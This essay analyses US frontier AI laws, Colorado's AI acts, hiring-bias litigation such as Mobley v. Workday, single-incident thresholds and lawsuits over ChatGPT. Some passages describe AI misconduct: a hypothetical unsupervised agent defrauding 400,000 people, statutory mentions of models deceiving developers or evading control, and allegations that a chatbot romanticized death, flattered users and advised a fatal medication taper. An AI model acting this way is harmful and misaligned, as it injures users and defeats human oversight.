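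Enforcing SB 53 probably takes little work, since it covers so few companies. The shortage of money is a better argument for a bigger budget, or for letting victims sue, than for broadening the law, because a broader law would require the same office to enforce duties on bias as well.

Supporters often reply that discrimination is already illegal, but enforcing those laws takes money too. Haven's own proposals offer a better answer, because she argued that testing before release, impact assessments and human review would help with both present harms and new threats. If she is right, officials who learn to read a company's risk assessments for pathogens will find it easier to read its assessments for bias. The skills overlap only partly, because judging a virology test takes different knowledge from judging a hiring audit. But the two kinds of work don't have to compete for every dollar, and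 Haven's point is a reason to design reporting rules that could later cover more harms.

### What the word "safety" covers

The New York and Illinois acts both have "safety" in their titles, and all three laws use the term "critical safety incidents" for the events that developers must report. "Safety" here mostly means protection from catastrophe. Dangerous advice from a chatbot to a patient isn't a safety incident under these laws, though the patient might expect it to be.

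Companies could wrongly conclude that the harms these laws leave out matter less. A developer's safety team has a limited budget, and its managers will spend it first on what the law requires them to publish. The team might then test for bias only when it has time. Law firms already describe this division to their clients. Goodwin, for example, writes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Haven anticipated part of this worry in 2023, when she urged people who work on making AI reflect human values to ask "whose safety is protected".

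The frontier laws leave other legal duties in force, and companies' lawyers will know this. That is the best reply to the argument that companies will treat the omitted harms as optional, and it defeats the argument where the duty not to discriminate applies.

A duty not to discriminate is different from a duty to look for discrimination and publish the findings, and SB 53 creates the second kind of duty only for catastrophic risk. The act also encourages, but does not require, developers to make their transparency reports match or exceed the industry's best practices. Developers may include their bias tests in these reports, but the frontier laws do not require them to publish the tests.

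The critics have not compared developers' bias testing before and after SB 53 took effect, so they have not shown that companies do less testing as a result. The hiring audits suggest that developers can still do this work when it is optional. The pro-White gap had disappeared from the newer models by 2024, well before any state had a frontier law. But if Gao and colleagues are right about the cause, the developers overcorrected, and outsiders found out only because three finance researchers ran their own test.

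### Who gets heard

The argument about power is the hardest to test and perhaps the most important to the critics. Haven asked Congress to make developers consult communities at every stage of an AI system, from design to retirement, even if that sometimes meant putting public input ahead of profit. Stanford Law School's post describes how frontier developers gain influence by hiring skilled lobbyists, funding academic research and shaping how people talk about regulating them. This may help explain why legislators settled for disclosure.

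People who suffer discrimination often can't tell that it has happened. In the hiring audits, researchers detect it by submitting the same application under two names and comparing the answers. A real applicant gets one answer, usually without an explanation, and can't see how someone else would have fared. Thousands of people could lose interviews for the same reason without ever finding one another or organizing to lobby.

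SB 53 treats these people unevenly. When the Department of Technology considers changes to the act's definitions, it must take account of input from stakeholders, including, in Goodwin's summary, academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The list isn't exclusive, so the department may also listen to unions and civil rights groups, but the act doesn't name them. The act does reserve seats for such groups on the 14-member body that would plan CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three members must represent labor organizations of affected workers, and another three must come from groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. But that body has no say over what counts as a catastrophe, and it exists only if the legislature provides the money.

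Supporters can reply that labor and consumer groups backed SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* also lists the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, as a supporter. This is a fair answer to any suggestion that only AI safety groups were behind the bill. It also counts against the fear of distraction, since unions have limited attention too and chose to give some of it to this bill.

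The reply is less convincing on power. A union can support a bill as better than nothing even if its members didn't get the protections they most wanted. Many of the people at risk, such as job seekers without a union, had no organization to speak for them.

Future victims of a catastrophe can't organize either, because nobody knows yet who would die in, say, an AI-assisted pandemic. A legislature that listened only to existing victims would never protect them. But rich and powerful people have reason to want protection from disasters, since they too can catch a virus or lose their savings in a cyberattack. They have less reason to want protection from language models that sort job applications, because few of them will ever have an application sorted that way.

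## Whether discrimination law covers what the frontier laws leave out

Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was illegal in the United States long before language models existed. Federal law has barred employers from discriminating by race or sex since 1964 and by age since 1967, with no exception for decisions made using software. Supporters of catastrophe-only laws are therefore right that other laws may cover harms that SB 53 leaves out. But a ban does little for a rejected applicant who can't find out that software discriminated against her or whom to sue. Several states have passed laws to address this problem, though the most ambitious, Colorado's, never took effect.

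### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI system that made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in one. It defined these as decisions that significantly affected someone's access to education, work, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the terms on which they got them. The act had no computing threshold and no minimum number of victims, so it covered even a single unlawful rejection.

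It addressed the harm of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected trait such as race, age, sex or disability. The word "impact" meant that the definition included disparate impact, the theory under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. A company could still test its own system for bias without the test counting as discrimination.

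The act required developers and deployers (businesses that use a system, such as employers and banks) to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. A developer had to tell its customers what kinds of data it had trained the system on, how it had tested for discrimination, and what it had done about the risks. If it discovered that a system already in use had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and the deployers it knew of. This reporting duty was roughly equivalent to critical safety incident reporting under the frontier laws, but it covered a harm that those laws omit.

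An employer had more to do: it needed a risk management program and had to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. It had to tell applicants about the system before making a decision. If it rejected them, it had to give the main reasons, explain how much the system had contributed, and let them correct wrong data and appeal.

A company that did all this gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. Nobody else could enforce the act, according to BillTrack50.

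The act would have covered some frontier developers, but a developer's duty of care extended only to the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. A developer that sold a model to a staffing firm for screening résumés would have had to consider discrimination. But the employer, not the developer, would probably have been responsible if a manager pasted résumés into a general chatbot on his own initiative. Even so, no other state came as close to what critics of SB 53 want, a legal duty to look for discrimination and report it.

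### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the act, Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

According to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, legislators introduced a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI Act on May 1, 2026, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, which led to a bipartisan committee whose recommendations the new act adopts. Robert Rodriguez, the senate majority leader, who sponsored both acts, called the first one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News'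 *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by xAI delays it. It covers much the same areas of life, apart from legal services, but asks much less of companies:

| | SB 24-205 (never took effect) | SB 26-189 (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
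| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care, for developers and deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | None |
| Developer's report of discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a rejection | Main reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the decision and the software's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review |
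| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says that one of the main changes is the removal of the duty to prevent discrimination. An employer can now comply without checking whether its software rejects Black applicants more often than White ones.

The remaining provisions could still be useful. A human reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available evidence, and may not default to the software's output. A rejected applicant can also ask for the software's name, version and developer, which her lawyer would need. But the employer has to provide a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company that rejects 50,000 people a year will probably argue that reviewing every rejection is not commercially reasonable.

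The new act is also easier for the developer of a general-purpose model to avoid, because a frontier developer can escape most of it by keeping hiring out of its advertising and contracts. A company that makes a component of a hiring system counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for that kind of use, or something similar, and it doesn't count if a customer built the component in without its knowledge. A chatbot that answers consumers' questions falls outside the act if its terms forbid using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets or intends it for them.

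The new act may help victims in one respect. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that when someone sues over a discriminatory automated decision under Colorado's existing civil rights law, the developer and the deployer share liability based on fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the act voids contract clauses that make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory acts, so a software vendor can no longer use its contract to pass that cost on to the employers that buy from it.

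Until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct most violations before the attorney general can act. Weiser's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise doesn't bind the department, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules at the same stage. An employer that violates the act through carelessness alone probably faces little risk of enforcement in 2027.

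### Illinois, New York City, California and Texas

Other places have rules that differ mainly in whether unequal effects are enough, and in who can take a company to court:

| Rule | Start | Who has duties | What it requires or forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to applicants | City agency |
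| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | Employers and their agents | Existing ban on discrimination, including unequal effects, applies to automated systems; four years of records | State agency and private lawsuits |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | Employers | No AI that has the effect of discriminating; no ZIP codes as a stand-in for race; notice | State agency and private lawsuits |
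| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Developers and deployers | No AI made or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney general |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | Businesses under the state's privacy act | Notice, a right to opt out, access to information | Privacy agency and attorney general |

Illinois does the most for individuals. Its hiring law, HB 3773, amends the state's Human Rights Act, so a rejected applicant can file a charge with a state agency and later go to court, without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. Illinois also has the strictest frontier law. Its legislature did roughly what Scott Wiener recommended in California, passing one law for catastrophes and another for hiring. But HB 3773 applies to employers, so neither law requires the developer of a frontier model to test it for bias.

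Texas's act covers developers as well as users, but unequal effects alone don't prove a violation. If a hiring model rejected twice as many Black applicants as White ones, the attorney general would still need evidence that someone intended to discriminate. Software bias usually comes from training data rather than intent, so the act will rarely apply to it. Federal law and the state's ordinary employment law still protect Texans.

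California has two sets of rules for employment decisions made with software. Its civil rights rules confirm that the state's discrimination law still applies when an employer uses software, and they make bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Its privacy rules deal with the information and choices people are given. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, warns that many automated systems may fall outside the privacy rules because those rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act. The privacy rules also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, so an employer whose managers actually review the software's rankings may not have to comply.

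Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state.

Bills closer to Colorado's original model have failed elsewhere. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which would have imposed similar duties on developers and deployers, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that existing laws protected consumers against discriminatory practices. In California, after Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 2930 failed, she introduced AB 1018, which would have required companies to evaluate automated decision systems and let people appeal the systems' decisions. It stalled in the state senate in September 2025. Supporters of SB 1047 had pointed to AB 2930 as the bill that would address discrimination,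 so these failures weaken the argument that each problem will get its own law.

### What happened under New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 has the longest record of any American law on hiring software. An employer that uses such software to make or substantially assist a hiring decision must have an independent auditor test it every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates the share of applicants from each racial group and sex that the software selects, then divides each share by the highest share to get an impact ratio. If the software selects 40 percent of White applicants, the highest share, and 30 percent of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.75.

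The law sets no passing score. An employer may keep using software with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it publishes the figure, but a lawyer could then use the figure against the employer, which gives employers a reason not to publish. The audit leaves out age and disability. A tool can also pass an audit overall and still systematically screen out Black applicants, according to Stanford research cited in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

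For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of compliance soon after enforcement began, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether software "substantially" assists their decisions, and an employer that decides it doesn't is not required to publish anything.

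A December 2025 audit by the New York State comptroller suggests the problem persisted after that study. The audit examined how New York City's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had relied on complaints and had received two in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

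Mills notes that the law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost more than $500,000, a serious sum for most employers. But detection was weak, because a complaint system relies on applicants knowing that software judged them, and the notices that were supposed to tell them were missing.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of ordinary discrimination law began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, the hiring software company whose June 2026 defeat was mentioned earlier. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no person had read his application.

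Workday replied that it only sells software and that employers do the hiring. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. She reasoned that a company can be liable as an agent if employers hand it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting candidates. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria mechanically, because it recommended some applicants and rejected others.

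Lin tested the idea on a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool would not have intended to discriminate, since they wouldn't know what it did. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, but she let his disparate impact claims proceed. Under a rule like the Texas AI act's, which requires intent, that dismissal would have ended the case.

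The case has since grown. In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim, and that July she included applicants whom Workday's HiredScore features had screened, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In March 2026 she held that federal age law lets job applicants, not just employees, sue over disparate impact. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts have held the opposite, HR Dive (2026) notes. An older applicant therefore can't bring such a claim in a federal court in Illinois or Florida, for example, but the age claim before Lin is nationwide and can include people who live in those states. In June she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to Workday's treatment of applicants elsewhere, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters.

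None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Workday adds that the plaintiffs described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

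Workday's last point is its strongest. If applicants fared equally badly without the software, the software may not be the cause. But the plaintiffs' descriptions don't give rejection rates, and a tool could make rejection somewhat more likely without applicants noticing. Comparing rates would require the ages and outcomes of everyone who applied, and nobody seems to have assembled those data in almost four years of litigation. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

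The plaintiffs have also lost the support of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which backed Mobley in 2024 and cited its own guidance on AI and unequal effects. The agency later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue, but they must now find and pay for the evidence without much federal help.

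### One rejected applicant

Suppose a 52-year-old Black woman in Denver applies to a national retailer in February 2027. The retailer screens applicants with software that a vendor built on a frontier model. She gets a rejection 40 minutes later.

Colorado's new act helps her at the start. The retailer had to tell her that it uses automated screening, and within 30 days it must describe the part the software played. She can ask for the vendor's name and a human review. If the retailer ignores these duties, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under the act.

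Her simplest claim is against the retailer, under federal or Colorado employment law, even though another company wrote the software. Without evidence of intentional discrimination, she would argue disparate impact, which means identifying a practice and showing that it causes an unequal result. The retailer could then defend a racial disparity by proving that the screening is job-related and necessary for the business, and she could answer that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. Her age claim is harder, because the retailer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

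She can't prove any of this from one rejection, so she needs figures for everyone who applied. Federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. If the software advances 30 percent of White applicants and has the 2.12-point gap that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo, the ratio is 0.93, well above 0.8. She could still rely on statistics if the retailer is large. With 10,000 applicants from each group, chance alone would produce a gap that big about once in a thousand times. With 500 from each group, it would do so almost half the time, and she would have no case.

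A small bias in a popular model can therefore keep many people from getting interviews, yet be impossible to prove at most of the companies where it happens. Suing the vendor would solve this problem, because its records combine applicants from many employers. But the applicant would need to rely on Judge Lin's ruling that a vendor can be an employer's agent, which a judge in Colorado may find persuasive but doesn't have to follow. She must also show that the retailer delegated the decision to the vendor, and the vendor will say, as Workday does, that human recruiters made the final choice.

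The developer of the frontier model is even harder to hold liable. The retailer delegated nothing to it and may not know which model the vendor uses. Mobley's case doesn't settle whether such a developer could be an agent, since it concerns a company that sold hiring tools to employers. If the developer had marketed its model for screening applicants, the applicant would have a better argument, and Colorado's rule dividing liability by fault might make the developer pay part of the damages. If it had sold only general access to the model, she would probably recover nothing from it.

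Her prospects would be different elsewhere. In Chicago she could sue the employer under Illinois law over the software's effects, including its effects on older workers, whom the federal appeals court there doesn't protect in the same way. In New York City she could look for the retailer's published audit, but she probably wouldn't find one. In Texas she couldn't use the state's AI act unless she could prove intent. She wouldn't have an easy claim against the developer in any of these places.

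### Which omitted harms have a working law

Enforcement of discrimination law has worked best against businesses that make or sell automated decisions, especially in housing and credit. In 2024 SafeRent, whose software scores prospective tenants, settled a class action for about $2.3 million after Black and Hispanic renters with housing vouchers said its scores discriminated against them. In 2025 Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, over claims that included unequal effects from its automated underwriting. Neither company admitted wrongdoing, but both cases relied on existing civil rights or consumer law rather than an AI statute. Discrimination law also works in hiring, though more slowly. Mobley's lawsuit against Workday has continued since 2023 without a ruling on whether the software was biased.

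Most of the protections that would help people discover discrimination have yet to take effect or appear to be weakly enforced. New York City's audit requirement has been in force for more than three years, with little sign that most employers comply or that the city checks. Colorado's notices and California's privacy rights don't start until January. Illinois's law is stronger, but it has been in force for less than a year, which is too short a time to judge it.

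Some harms fall outside discrimination law, so they can occur even when everyone obeys it. One is the disadvantage that Vohra and Ravikiran measured for applicants who appear low on a list. A patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice also has no discrimination claim and must rely on other kinds of law.

The clearest gap is that no American state requires a frontier developer to test a general-purpose model for bias before release. From January, Colorado will require a developer that sells a model for hiring to tell its customers about "known risks", but a developer that never tests for bias has no known risk to disclose.

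## How harms spread over many people fare under a single-incident test

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. At that scale, a fault that seriously harms one user in a million each week would harm 800 people a week and more than 40,000 a year. If each case is a separate incident, the single-incident test does not add them together.

In many cases, the list of dangerous conduct would exclude everyday harm even without the single-incident test. Critics of the laws sometimes treat that test as the main reason the laws leave such harm out.

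### A billing fault, sixty deaths and a fraud

In Example A, a phone company uses a frontier model to run its billing. After an update, the model misreads a discount rule and overcharges 20 million customers by $60 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Money that customers have paid is easier to call property than wages they never earned, so the loss probably exceeds the threshold. One faulty update caused all of it, and if the bills went out on one night, a court might well treat this as a single incident.

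The law still wouldn't cover it. Theft requires intent to take someone else's property, and theft by false pretense requires a knowing lie. A model that misreads a discount rule meets neither requirement, and doing its job badly doesn't count as evading anyone's control. The same is true of a model that merely sets prices too high. If the model invented fees to meet a revenue target and nobody was supervising it, the case would be closer to theft.

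In Example B, 60 people die by suicide over a year after conversations with the same chatbot, and investigators conclude that its replies materially contributed to every death. The toll exceeds the threshold of 50, but most people would call these 60 incidents, because the victims didn't know one another and died on different days after different conversations. The families' lawyers could answer that one design choice, such as training the model to agree with its users, contributed to all of them.

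Even if a court accepted that argument, the conduct would not be on the list. The chatbot didn't help with a weapon of mass destruction or escape anyone's control. Encouraging a suicide is not normally murder, and California treats it as a separate felony. Example B therefore fails two conditions, and legislators would have to change both to cover it.

SB 1047 came closer to covering harms spread over many people, because it had no single-incident test and covered many more crimes, possibly including encouraging a suicide. A court would still have had to decide whether 60 deaths in a year were "mass casualties".

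Example C is an automated fraud. Someone tells an agent built on a frontier model to make money and leaves it alone. The agent invents an investment firm, contacts people by phone and email, and over nine months takes an average of $3,000 each from 400,000 victims, or $1.2 billion in all. The amount qualifies, and so does the conduct, which is theft by false pretense with no meaningful human oversight. Whether the fraud meets the threshold therefore depends on whether all nine months of it count as a single incident.

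| Example | Above the threshold? | Listed conduct? | Single incident? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Billing fault, 20 million people, $60 each | Yes, $1.2 billion | No | Arguably | The conduct list |
| B. Chatbot, 60 deaths in a year | Yes | No | Probably not | Either condition is enough to exclude it |
| C. Automated fraud, $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes, if nobody supervises the agent | Disputed | The single-incident test |

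The test can also matter for the attacks that legislators had in mind. Suppose a man uses a model's help to make a nerve agent and releases it in two cities a week apart, killing 30 people in each. This is legally a catastrophe only if the two releases count as one incident. How they are counted would make little difference to the developer's duties before the attack, because a model that can help kill 30 people twice can probably help kill 60 at once, and the developer would have to assess that risk anyway. It would matter more after the attack, when the developer had to decide whether a catastrophic risk had materialized.

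### What "single incident" could mean

The statutes don't define "single incident." A narrow reading limits an incident to what happens at roughly one time and place, while a broad reading includes everything that follows from one cause or plan.

The text gives the broad reading some support. The incident must involve a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can last for months. AGORA's copy of SB 53 also uses "incident" for a model that deceives its developer with "deceptive techniques", and the plural suggests something longer than a moment. If every victim were a separate incident, the billion-dollar threshold for theft would apply only when a model stole from one extremely rich victim, such as a bank. Yet the legislature specifically mentioned theft by false pretense, which often takes a little from each of many victims.

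The drafting history favors the narrow reading, because the legislature deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July 2025 draft of SB 53, and a nine-month fraud is clearly a scheme. Courts often infer from such a deletion that legislators didn't want the law to cover what the deleted words described, although drafters also cut words they think are redundant.

SB 1047 had also added harms together, by covering "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarized as damage from "related incidents". California's legislators therefore had two existing ways to add up connected harms when they wrote the final text of SB 53, and they used neither. New York made a similar choice when it rewrote the RAISE Act and added the single-incident test.

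The nine-month fraud probably falls outside the laws. The result would probably be different if the agent had broken into one payment company and emptied the same 400,000 accounts overnight. Although the victims would lose just as much, the laws would be more likely to apply because the thefts would look much more like one event.

### One occurrence or many

Insurance lawyers have argued over a similar question for decades, because many policies pay up to a fixed limit for each "occurrence".

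The best-known dispute followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Silverstein Properties had leased the World Trade Center that summer and bought about $3.5 billion of cover per occurrence from about two dozen insurers. Two hijacked planes hit the towers sixteen minutes apart. Silverstein could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attacks were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), a federal appeals court reached different results for different insurers, depending on whether their forms defined "occurrence". Three insurers had agreed to a form that treated all losses from "one cause or ... one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, whatever the time or area involved. The court held that no reasonable person could find more than one occurrence under that definition. A fourth insurer, Travelers,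 had used a form that didn't define "occurrence". The court found the term ambiguous and left the number of occurrences to a jury, which could consider what the parties had meant.

Juries then split along similar lines. Business Insurance's *Federal appeals court upholds WTC verdicts* (2006) reports that one jury treated the attack as one event for nearly half of the insurers, so they owed only one limit, while another treated it as two events for nine others, so they could owe two.

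The 2003 opinion also discusses an older case with wording close to SB 53's. Two parts of a mine building's roof had collapsed under heavy snow, several days apart. The judge asked the jury whether the losses came from "a single, continuous event or incident" or from separate events that were not causally related. The jury found two occurrences, and the appeals court let the verdict stand. Under that instruction, Example C could count as one event, because one plan connects the thefts and the agent may never have stopped working, or as several, because each victim fell for a separate lie.

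Courts can count closely connected events as separate incidents because of their timing. Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Rules That Series of Related Events Constitutes Three Separate Accidents* (2015) describes a truck that hit an overpass and lost its dump box on the highway. One vehicle struck the box within five minutes, and another struck it no more than twenty minutes after that. The court counted three accidents. It applied New York's usual test because the insurance policy had no language grouping separate incidents. The final frontier AI laws have no such language either.

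*The Law of Describing Accidents* (Murray, 2009) surveys these disputes and reports that most courts count causes but disagree about which cause to count. Some look for the root cause. One such court treated an employer's discrimination against many women as one occurrence because a single set of employment policies caused it. Others count the acts that made the insured company liable. One such court found eight occurrences when an importer made eight sales of contaminated birdseed to dealers. A small minority of courts use an effects test, under which every injury is a separate occurrence. When a faulty clamp on a truck damaged thousands of appliances, one of these courts counted each appliance as an occurrence.

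Murray uses an invented importer of animal medicines to compare the tests. The importer keeps its warehouse lights off to save electricity and, as a result, sends the wrong drug to each of 12 dealers. Each dealer supplies 10 farmers, whose animals die. A court that looks for the root cause finds one occurrence, the lights-out policy. A court that counts wrongful acts finds 12, and a court that counts effects finds 120.

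The tests would probably treat the three AI examples like this:

| Example | Root cause | Acts that create liability | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Billing fault | 1 | Up to 20 million | 20 million |
| B. Sixty deaths | 1, if one design flaw caused them all | 1 or 60, since courts disagree about defective products | 60 |
| C. Automated fraud | 1 | Up to 400,000 | 400,000 |

Murray thought the existing tests gave inconsistent results and proposed a statistical one. Losses would be separate occurrences if they were independent, so that one loss did not change the probability of another. The overcharges in Example A would clearly count as one occurrence, because one customer's wrong bill makes it very likely that others got one too. Investigators would need data to classify the 60 deaths. A sudden rise in deaths after a model update would suggest a common source, while a steady, low rate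 would be harder to interpret.

Insurance rulings do not bind a court interpreting a frontier AI law. A judge reading SB 53 would ask what the legislature intended, whereas courts read an insurance policy for what the parties intended and, in liability cases, also consider whether injured outsiders get paid. Even within insurance law, the appeals court in the World Trade Center case would not assume that rules from liability insurance applied to property insurance.

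The incentives also differ. Murray points out that an insurer may argue for one occurrence in one case and many in the next, depending on the deductible and the limit, whereas a developer would nearly always prefer many small incidents because none of them would reach the threshold. The insurance cases are still a warning to drafters, because the parties spent years in litigation when the policy didn't say how to add losses together. When it did, the court could answer the question itself.

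### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Example B resembles real litigation more closely than the other two. By December 1, 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most accuse the company of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product. Some of the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT damaged their own mental health, so the number of lawsuits is not a count of deaths.

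One plaintiff is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes Mathias as a peacemaker among his friends who liked art and photography. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT raised existential ideas unprompted, romanticized death, and did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced the case in October along with two other cases. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026), a mother also blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death.

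A central question in the San Francisco litigation is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can argue that a defect in its design caused the harm, without proving that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says it is a service, which would leave the families with claims that are harder to prove, such as negligence. The allegations remain unproven.

Some other lawsuits concern deaths that were not suicides. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (2026). Another suit concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026), OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no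 duty to warn anyone.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in separate but coordinated cases, and Florida had filed its own in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly allege OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The complaints cite suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. A state that sues over misleading safety claims can present all of these harms together, without showing that 50 people were hurt in one incident, because its case depends on what the company told the public.

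These cases show that existing law can deal with harm spread over many people, but only after it has happened. They don't require a developer to look for a pattern in advance. Each family in San Francisco must still prove what caused one particular death, even though a single judge is handling the cases together.

### What the company's own figures can show

OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to MLex's *OpenAI estimates 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent* (2025). It estimates that 0.07 percent show possible signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported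 the larger figure.

The figures measure how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many people it harmed. Most of those users may have been in distress before they opened the app, and some may have found help through it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent.

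These figures are hard to turn into a number of deaths. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If a law counted every suicide by a user, the total would pass 50 within hours. Counting only the deaths the chatbot contributed to would require identifying them among the 72,000, which nobody can do from usage figures alone.

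### Laws on companion chatbots

Legislators responded to the suicides with separate laws. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) describes legislators hearing from parents whose teenage children had died after talking to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. California passed the first comprehensive companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. The law centers on disclosures and safety protocols, such as connecting users to a crisis hotline when they express suicidal thoughts, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026). It took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53.

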